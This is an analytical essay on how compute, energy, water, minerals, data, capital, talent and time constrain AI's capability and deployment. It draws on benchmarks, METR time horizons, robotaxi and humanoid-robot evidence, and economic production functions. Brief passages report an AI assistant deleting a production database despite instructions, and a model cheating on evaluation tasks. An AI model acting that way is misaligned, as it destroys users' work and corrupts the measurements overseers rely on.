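# How compute, energy, water, minerals, data, capital, talent and time shape the future of AI

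## What the framework weighs and where it comes from

How far artificial intelligence (AI) spreads and what it becomes depend on both what AI systems can do and what people need to build and run them. Forecasts focus mostly on what the systems can do, or their capability. This framework weighs capability against eight resources: compute (computing power), energy, water, minerals, data, capital, talent and time.

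In October 2025, Microsoft's chief financial officer told investors on an earnings call that Azure, the cloud platform on which the company runs AI, had been short of capacity for several quarters. Microsoft owned AI chips that it could not use because it lacked data centre space with electricity, according to a 2026 study of AI as a system by the consultancy McKinsey. A model that can draft a letter for one person can draft letters for millions, but only if somebody finds the chips, buildings and power to run it millions of times a day.

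Capability has four dimensions in this framework. Accuracy is how often a system gets a single task right. Reliability is how consistently it gets the task right across repeats, varied conditions and long chains of steps. Autonomy is how long and complex a job it can finish without human help. Embodiment is the ability to act in the physical world through a vehicle, robot or other machine.

Compute is the computing work available to train and run AI, which engineers count in operations or chips. Energy is mostly the electricity that runs the chips and their cooling equipment. Water carries heat out of data centres, and power generation and chip manufacturing consume it too. Minerals are the raw materials of the hardware, and the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a range of them, from silicon and copper to lithium, cobalt and rare earths. Data is the text, images,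 recordings and human feedback that systems learn from. Capital is the money that pays for everything before revenue arrives. Talent means researchers and engineers, as well as the electricians and builders who put up the sites. Time is the delay between starting something, such as a power line or a doctorate, and being able to use it.

Scholars call this kind of approach sociotechnical because it considers a technology together with the people, institutions and material systems it depends on. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, gives the main reason for taking it. The same technical capability can support a professional's judgement or replace the professional, depending on employers, labour institutions and rules.

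Development means designing, training and refining an AI system, while deployment means putting it to use. Training is the computation that produces a model by learning from a vast body of data, and inference is running the finished model to answer or act. One training run takes far more compute than one inference, but a popular service performs inference for enormous numbers of people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference takes most AI compute overall, and cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that it made up 90% of the workload there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed scientific assessment, reports that most of AI companies' compute spending goes to research and development. Both may be right, since the 2024 estimate includes web search and translation, while the 2026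 figure covers only what AI companies spend.

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently sets the limit, so adding more of the others helps little. In 2023 the constraint was the manufacturing step that packages Nvidia's H100 processor together with its memory. Only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could do this at the necessary scale, and McKinsey notes reports of buyers waiting up to 11 months for a finished server. More electricity would not have shortened the wait. Two years later, Microsoft did not have enough power to run all the chips it had.

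Some countries also reach these constraints before others. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between nations, represents the growth of a country's AI resources (skilled labour, water, electricity and infrastructure) as an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off at domestic limits, or later if the country can use foreign supplies. It is a hypothesis about how these resources usually grow, and nobody has fitted it to a particular country.

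Scarcity affects how fast AI spreads (its pace) and which AI people build, where and for whom (its direction). A single resource can affect both. *The Weakest Link*, from the American advocacy group ARI, describes energy as a limit on where, how fast and how broadly computing infrastructure can expand. Direction is easier to overlook, because a forecast can get the pace of AI right and still miss who benefits. According to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), the benefits could tilt toward rich countries if poorer ones keep selling raw materials while effectively paying more for energy and financing.

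### Stocks, flows, assets and time

Resources run short in different ways, and the way a resource runs short largely decides what would relieve the shortage.

Minerals are a stock that people use up. Miners dig the better ore first, and as grades fall, each ton of refined metal takes more energy and water. Industry can switch to another material, but *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of AI, points out that substitution needs time, capital and a physical alternative. Data is also a stock, but training a model on a book leaves the book intact, and any number of developers can use the same copy. The supply of good material that a given developer has not already used does shrink, though people keep adding to it.

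Energy and water are flows. A power station can deliver only so much electricity in a year, and a river basin only so much water, however much a buyer pays. A data centre that draws its full share leaves less for other users that year, but unlike mining a deposit, this does not reduce the next year's supply unless it overdraws an aquifer.

Compute and talent are assets that people can build and then use for years. Factories make chips, and universities and employers train specialists. Officials can count, track and withhold chips because they are physical objects. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, they are easy to share and one person's use takes nothing away from another's. Governments that want to slow a rival's AI therefore restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment.

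Capital is hard to classify. It is a yearly flow while investors are supplying it and an asset once a company has turned it into a building. Its distinctive use is to buy more of the other resources.

Money can shorten some waits, but it cannot buy time outright. TSMC responded to the packaging shortage by adding capacity faster than it ever had. Other waits have grown longer. According to McKinsey, the median new American power plant takes about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, up from less than two years in 2008. Meanwhile, the length of task that AI can reliably handle, measured by how long a human expert would need, has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. If that rate held, task length would double about fifteen times in the five years it takes to bring a power plant into operation.

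### From three inputs to a whole system

The best-known list of AI's inputs consists of computing power, algorithms and data. Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published in 2020 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long divided the field this way, and Buchanan presented the division to policymakers to help them understand the technology. His main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. OpenAI's engineers filtered almost a trillion words down to about 540 gigabytes, devised an algorithm with around 175 billion learned parameters, and ran it for days on high-performance computers. The triad leaves out both the engineers who did this work and the electricity the computers used.

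Sastry and colleagues kept the triad and added human capital, the people who orchestrate the other three. They have good evidence for treating talent as a separate input. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a better idea but worked with roughly the amounts of data and compute that had been available before. Energy still has no entry of its own in this version, and comes up mainly because a large data centre's power draw helps regulators locate the site.

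In May 2024 AI executives gave Axios a longer list, saying they were short of electricity, computing power, chips, data and engineering talent (*Behind the Curtain*, 2024). *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) added energy to the formal scheme. Its five components are humans and organisations, algorithms, data, compute and energy. The model is designed for regulation, which affects the choice of components. It includes humans because somebody must bear legal liability and an AI system cannot, not because specialists are scarce. It includes energy partly because governments already control its supply, and partly because electricity use is a simple measure of how much computing a service does. The group compared existing rules with the five components and found that neither the European Union nor China regulated AI's energy use. The model does not include water,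 minerals, capital or time as components.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the triad, naming compute, algorithmic techniques and data as the key inputs and treating chip manufacturing and energy as possible limits on compute. This framework is reasonable for predicting how capable the best models will be, but less useful for predicting who will get to use them or which town's water will cool the hardware.

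Environmental and development researchers started instead from physical resources. The World Economic Forum's *Building Resilient and Scalable AI Value Chains* (2026) describes a nexus, a set of mutually dependent systems, made up of AI, energy, water, minerals and land. It leaves out data, talent, capital and time. A companion paper from the same month, *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), which the Forum wrote with the consultancy Bain, comes closest to covering the eight resources. It starts from compute, connectivity and data storage, then adds technical prerequisites (energy, water, land, hardware and cybersecurity) and institutional ones (policy, talent and capital). It does not list minerals or time, and it treats data more as something to store and move than as a scarce resource to learn from.

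Water and minerals are much easier to list than to measure. *Water-Energy-Data nexus reveals sustainability gaps and priorities for AI infrastructure* (2026) used language models to synthesise 12,825 studies on topics from mining to electronic waste. Researchers had studied data centres' operational energy use more than their water use or indirect demands, and had seldom studied how a demand in one place shifts to another. The IMF also found that the industry reports little publicly on data centres' use of electricity, water or minerals.

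Herrera, a computer scientist at the University of Granada, replaces the list with a sequence, F → I → C → P. Finance pays for infrastructure. Infrastructure conditions what capability developers can produce and run. Capability makes productivity possible but does not guarantee it. The sequence then loops back, because investors commit money today on the strength of the productivity they expect later. Trouble builds when expected productivity stays well above realised productivity: companies carry debts that their revenue may not cover, and firms may automate in haste to justify what they have spent. Herrera writes the whole dependence as

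P = Φ(F, I, C, G | A, O, H, T)

where G is governance, A is an organisation's ability to absorb AI, O is the redesign of work so that AI complements staff, H is the concentration of control in few hands, and T is adaptation over time, since finance, technology and institutions move at different speeds. Φ is a function that nobody has specified. Herrera is explicit that the expression is conceptual and that the article tests no hypothesis, which limits what it can do: a formula that only names the things that matter cannot turn out wrong.

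Unlike the triad and the pentad, the sequence still separates what AI can do from what anyone gains from it, and it shows the loop in which hopes about AI lead people to finance its hardware. But it is less detailed. It groups chips, data centres, energy, networks, data, supply chains and technical labour under "infrastructure", so a shortage of electrical transformers and a shortage of training data look the same in the diagram.

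The broadest scheme comes from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, which divides AI into foundations, transmission and outcomes. Foundations are capabilities, research, physical resources and the stance of institutions; transmission is the work of adopting AI and adapting to it; outcomes range from productivity to geopolitics. The scheme names seven of the eight resources, and the eighth, time, recurs as the mismatch between the fast pace of models and the slow pace of construction. But the resources are scattered among many other factors, and the institute says its categories overlap. It also expects the next constraints to lie more in applications, skills and workflows than in hardware. McKinsey sells advice on reorganising companies, so this forecast calls for some caution, although the firm's survey of 1,719 respondents offers some support for it. Nearly nine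 in ten said their organisations regularly use AI in at least one function, but outside a small group of high performers only about a quarter reported redesigning workflows around it.

In the table, "partly" marks a resource that sits inside a broader item or appears in a narrower sense.

| Framework | Compute | Energy | Water | Minerals | Data | Capital | Talent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
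| AI triad (CSET) | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Triad plus human capital (Sastry and colleagues) | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| AI Pentad (Gao and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | partly | no |
| Nexus (World Economic Forum) | partly | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Infrastructure prerequisites (World Economic Forum, with Bain) | yes | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | yes | no |
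| Finance to productivity (Herrera) | partly | partly | no | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Systems framework (McKinsey) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |

The framework is a synthesis, as no known text sets exactly these eight resources against accuracy, reliability, autonomy and embodiment. Other work follows a similar general plan. OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), for example, sorts futures by level of capability and treats uncertainty about inputs separately.

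The framework has no separate entries for land, connectivity, cybersecurity or public policy, although any of them can stop a data centre. The omission of algorithms is more serious, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits them with a further two- to sixfold gain in performance each year. The framework counts them indirectly, through the talent that invents them and through effective compute, which is compute adjusted for the extra capability that better algorithms get from the same number of operations. The eight inputs also depend on one another. Making a chip takes minerals, electricity, water, skilled labour, capital and months of factory time, so anyone adding up the constraints risks counting a copper shortage twice, once under minerals and again under compute.

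## Capability: accuracy, reliability, autonomy and embodiment

People use the eight resources to make AI systems capable, but no single score describes what those systems can do. For example, a model that solves research-level mathematics problems may still refund a customer the wrong amount.

### Accuracy

Developers usually measure accuracy with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and report the share that a model gets right. One of the hardest is FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. Its main part has about 300 problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), and a harder tier adds a few dozen more. Epoch keeps nearly all of them private so that models cannot learn the answers in training, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive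 access to a subset.

Models now score close to the maximum on the test. Benjamin Todd, a writer who expected faster progress than most forecasters, had predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September, as Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

A benchmark on which the best models score this high is close to saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate good models from better ones. This is partly due to chance. On a test of 300 problems, a score of 94% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way, because another 300 problems of the same kind would have produced a slightly different result. A model that scores 96% may therefore be no better. When scores were near 30%, the margin was wider, at about five points, but scores could then differ by far more than that.

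Faulty questions also matter more as scores approach the maximum. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) discarded 24 of 50 customer service tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. If the answer key is wrong, a model that reasons correctly loses the mark, so the last few points reflect the quality of the test. Near-perfect scores can also hide differences in ability, because two models that solve every task in a test might differ enormously on problems that nobody has solved.

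Test makers respond by writing harder tests. Epoch released a revised FrontierMath of 338 problems in June 2026, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, and also keeps a separate collection of unsolved research questions. Specialist mathematicians and purpose-built programs check any proposed solutions to those questions. Another gauge is how much mathematicians use AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of that rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose their use.

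All of this concerns work where a computer or an expert can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Epoch AI found that AI progress had recently accelerated on three measures, with the gains concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted both fields, and both suit reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results, because software can check the results automatically. Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a good guide to what models can do on checkable problems, but a much weaker guide to how they would handle a vague request from a manager.

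### Reliability

Small failure rates compound over a long job. A job with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ if each step succeeds independently with probability p. At 99% per step, an agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or a database) completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the job 90% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
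|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold cut in the failure rate lets the agent take ten times as many steps with the same odds of success. But on an ordinary benchmark of single steps, the agents in the first two rows would score less than one percentage point apart.

The calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the job and that nobody notices, but real agents can check their work. Suppose that each step fails 1% of the time, a checker catches nine errors in ten, and the agent then retries the step. The failure rate per step falls to about 0.11%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%, with no improvement in the underlying model. Programmers have many such checkers, including automated tests, but someone planning a marketing campaign has very few.

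Retrying a whole job helps less than an agent's average success rate suggests, because attempts at the same task are not independent. If they were, an agent that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI, gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks near the limit of its ability, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only where results are mixed, so even unlimited attempts would solve about two thirds of the tasks. Someone must also be able to recognise the successful attempt.

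Some mistakes allow no second attempt. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. An early error can also corrupt everything built on it, in which case the simple formula is too optimistic.

To measure consistency directly, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that call for web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps, while τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and bookings. For each task they took the share of successful runs, p̂, and scored consistency as

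C = (2p̂ − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. A task that an agent always solves scores 1, and so does a task that it always fails, which keeps consistency separate from accuracy. Four successes in five score only 0.36. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, even though accuracy rose substantially. Agents often failed to repeat tasks they could solve, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents coped well with broken tools but struggled when someone rephrased a request. Recent models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules, but on GAIA they had become no better at telling their own successes from their failures.

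This is the best evidence available on reliability, but it is narrow. It covers two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest. The researchers also switched off the deliberate randomness in models' answers where the settings allowed it, so models may be less consistent in everyday use than in these tests.

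Consistency scores also don't measure how severe failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, points out that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so an average can hide the catastrophic ones. It recommends measuring how often an agent succeeds in every one of several repeated trials without side effects. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent run passes five in a row only 59% of the time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that financial firms set minimum results before testing begins and keep each measure separate rather than combining them into one score.

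A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a thousand runs. Five runs per task can expose an unreliable agent but are too few to show that an agent is reliable.

### Autonomy

The standard measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model would have a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and it serves as a measure of difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, though people often misread the horizon as how long an AI can work alone.

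METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human time, an expert estimates one. Models then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

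Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Setting p to 80% gives a shorter horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on the model and can be large. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. If failures occurred at a constant rate per minute of work, as in the simple arithmetic of steps, the 80% horizon would be nearly four hours, about a third of the 50% one, but the actual ratio is closer to a tenth. Length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model, so models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones. For an employer who needs work done correctly four times in five, the 80% horizon is the relevant figure. METR publishes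 no 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

The 50% time horizon rose quickly until the test began to run out of tasks long enough to measure it. In January, METR (2026) introduced the 228-task suite behind most of the year's figures. Only 31 of those tasks take a person eight hours or longer. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had already reached half of the 24 hours Cotra had forecast for the end of the year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures for the two models that followed.

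| Model | Period of METR's estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval or range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Metavert |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | no robust figure | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how cheating counts | Metavert |

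The entry for GPT-5.6 Sol is unusual because the model cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR endorsed none of these figures. An agent that reaches the stated goal by breaking the rules shows some skill, but few employers would want it to work unsupervised for a week.

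Even without cheating, the error bars are wide, mainly because so few tasks are long. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. METR (2026) tested how much other reasonable modelling choices would change the results. Fitting different curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, although Anthropic said it had not trained on them. Human completion times are also noisy. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. METR's rough correction for this noise would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though that estimate is very uncertain.

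Outside analysts have found the trend more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take people through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's own corrections lowered them. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, an untested bias that could distort the doubling time as well.

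Steady doubling of AI time horizons need not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. On this reading, the recent doublings represent more progress than the early ones.

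The larger dispute is over whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times start without background knowledge, much like new contractors. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for research work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is weaker because the longer horizons are projected from other benchmark scores, not measured by METR. Even if those projections are several times too long, a wide gap would remain between test tasks and office work.

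METR has begun to test messier work itself, and in November 2026 it published results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially but judgement lagged. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

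Earlier that month, METR (2026) similarly judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before publication, but METR approved the final version.

### Embodiment

The strongest evidence that AI can act in the physical world comes from driverless taxis. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million of those miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with serious injury or death were 95% lower, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

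Waymo publishes this comparison itself, but outsiders can check much of it. Federal rules require the company to report its crashes, it releases the underlying data, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. The main difficulty is measuring the human crash rate, because drivers do not report every crash to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and those were also 82% lower.

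The reduction varied by city, from 90% in San Francisco to 65% in Los Angeles, largely because human drivers in San Francisco have far more injury crashes per mile. It also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and even a perfect driver cannot always avoid being hit from behind.

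The human benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones, so the result does not show that Waymo beats a sober, attentive driver by the same margin. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. None of the cities gets much snow, and the human figures exclude freeways.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.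 By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

These events expose a risk that crashes per mile cannot capture, though they do not overturn the crash figures, which concern other roads. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so an unusual situation that confuses one car may confuse several at once, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. A regulator may reasonably react to that risk before anyone gets hurt.

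General-purpose robots are much further behind. Manufacturers build humanoid robots, with arms and often legs, so that one machine can do many jobs in places designed for people. So far, the robots with documented deployments do only a few narrow jobs. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* summarises a July review that found real industrial use at only a few named sites.

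Agility Robotics has one of the longest records. Its robot Digit handles bearing components at a South Carolina factory owned by the parts maker Schaeffler, and has worked more than 65,000 hours across customers' sites, according to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*. That is about what 31 full-time employees work in a year. The Chinese company Agibot ran eight robots around the clock from June 23 to 28, 2026 on a tablet production line in Nanchang, where they loaded, unloaded and moved parts accurately to within a millimetre. IIoT World puts the success rate at 99.9% over 140 hours. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) calls the same run "prototype validation" but also claims actual production. The first description is fairer, since the run lasted six days on one line.

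Fastening parts is harder than carrying them. In March 2026, two humanoids at the Chinese company Xiaomi's electric car factory installed nuts on the assembly line with a 90.2% success rate over three hours, according to the *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* compiled by New Market Pitch, which sells market reports. Each cycle took 76 seconds, so at one installation per cycle there would be a failure about every 13 minutes, and somebody has to deal with each one. Speed is another weakness. UBTech, whose Walker robots have worked in several Chinese car factories, is still aiming for 80% of human productivity, according to MERICS, a research institute that studies China.

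Tesla's use of its Optimus humanoid robot has fallen far short of its announcements. Elon Musk predicted that thousands would be working in the company's factories by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was not in material use there, and by July Tesla had not disclosed any verified unit from its new production line, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

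Almost all of the robot figures come from the companies that make or use the machines. The figures have no equivalent of Waymo's public crash reports or its human benchmark. They also usually omit how often a person stepped in, which a factory manager would need to know before buying more robots.

### From capability to deployment

The evidence suggests a rough match between dimensions of capability and resources, though this is an inference that nobody has measured. Accuracy depends most on training compute, which developers have used to greatest effect on problems that software can grade. Reliability depends on inference compute, because five attempts use about five times as much as one, every check adds more, and a test of 3,000 runs uses compute for each run. Autonomy probably depends most on data, specifically long tasks with gradable results, and METR's shortage of such tasks suggests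 that writing them takes a lot of expert labour. Embodiment depends on capital and time, because a company has to build a fleet or a production line before it can learn from one. Robots also need recordings of movement to learn from and magnets for their motors.

A gain in one dimension may not change deployment if another is holding users back. For example, a person might need an hour to do a job, 20 minutes to check an AI's attempt at it, and the full hour to redo a failed attempt. The job then takes 26 minutes on average with an AI that succeeds 90% of the time, and 23 minutes with one that succeeds 95% of the time. Halving the failures saves only three minutes because the user still has to check every attempt. Knowing which attempts to check would save far more, but Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability had not improved on GAIA. They add that an agent with 90% success may be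 a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working alone.

Vehicles and robots face similar limits. Waymo stopped driving on California's freeways despite its record on city streets. Most humanoid robots run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, and a better AI model would not extend that. UBTech's answer is a robot that swaps its own battery.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real office tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its overall index of AI capability. Even if a model did meet that standard, organisations would still need time to change how they work.

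## How several scarce inputs combine into one limit

How much a shortage of one resource limits AI depends on how well the others can substitute for it. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates the quantities of inputs to the amount of output.

### Fixed proportions and partial substitution

The simplest production function allows no substitution at all. Output equals the smallest of the scaled inputs:

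Y = min(X/m, Z/n)

In a Leontief function, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, output is Y = min(X/m, Z/n), where X and Z are the amounts of two inputs and m and n are the amounts of each that one unit of output requires. Suppose every 1,000 chips need 1.5 megawatts of power. A company with 100,000 chips and 90 megawatts can run only 60,000 of them. Buying another 50,000 chips would not increase output, while another 15 megawatts would bring 10,000 idle chips into use. Microsoft was in roughly this position when it had chips it could not plug in.

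Fixed proportions describe a finished data centre fairly well. Over several years they are too strict, because the company can buy chips that do more work per watt. The constant-elasticity form allows for this:

Y = (aX^r + (1 − a)Z^r)^(1/r)

Here a is the weight on X, between 0 and 1, and r sets how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how strongly a cost-minimising firm reacts to relative prices. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% rise in the relative price of X leads the firm to use about 0.5% less X per unit of Z. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues introduced this form in 1961 for capital and labour. The form includes fixed proportions as the case where the elasticity is 0.

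At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. If a is 0.5, Z stays at 1 and X rises from 1 to 10, the formula becomes 1/Y = 0.5/10 + 0.5/1 = 0.55, so output rises to about 1.8. Raising X further shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second stays at 0.5, so output can never exceed 2.

| Elasticity | Output at X = 10 | Output at X = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
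| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1, a fixed supply of one caps output, however much people add of the other. Neither input is essential when the elasticity is above 1.

Evidence from the wider economy suggests an elasticity below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the American economy as a set of tasks that machines or people can do, and assumes an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. It cites estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for capital and labour. It also reports that the share of business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. When the elasticity is below 1, an input's share of income falls in this way as the input becomes more abundant. In the example above, X starts with half of all income. After the tenfold increase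 it earns 9% at an elasticity of 0.5, but 76% at an elasticity of 2.

None of these figures measures how well chips can replace electricity, or electricity can replace data. For compute and researchers, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 with one version of its model and about −0.10 with another, so it is uncertain even whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

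A single constant elasticity is also a strong assumption. *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016), a critique of climate-economy models, notes that economists designed the constant-elasticity form for capital and labour, and expected neither to take over completely. New technologies often do take over, along an S-shaped curve, so an elasticity that fits small changes can be wrong for large ones.

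### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers reached a similar result by timing programs. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the overall speedup, p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 90 of them a hundredfold. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9 and the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 hours and runs about nine times faster overall.

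Making the fast part another hundred times faster would save less than an hour, while halving the slow part would save five hours. Even if AI did the fast part instantly, the whole process would be at most ten times faster.

Amdahl's law is the constant-elasticity form with an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.9 on the improved part. The two match because the times of two necessary stages add up. Any process made of consecutive steps therefore has a fairly low elasticity.

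Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same job. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with faster machines take on bigger jobs. If the slow part still takes six minutes of every hour and the fast part fills the other 54, they get through about 90 hours of old work each hour. Whether Amdahl or Gustafson is the better guide depends on whether the slow part grows with the job. A programmer with AI can write far more code, but if somebody has to review every line, the reviewing grows too and Amdahl's limit applies again.

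### Scaling laws and effective compute

Scaling laws relate a model's prediction error to its number of parameters (the values it learns), the amount of training data, and the compute used in training. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Charts in a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues show error falling as a power law in each quantity, which means that multiplying the quantity by a fixed factor cuts the error by a fixed proportion.

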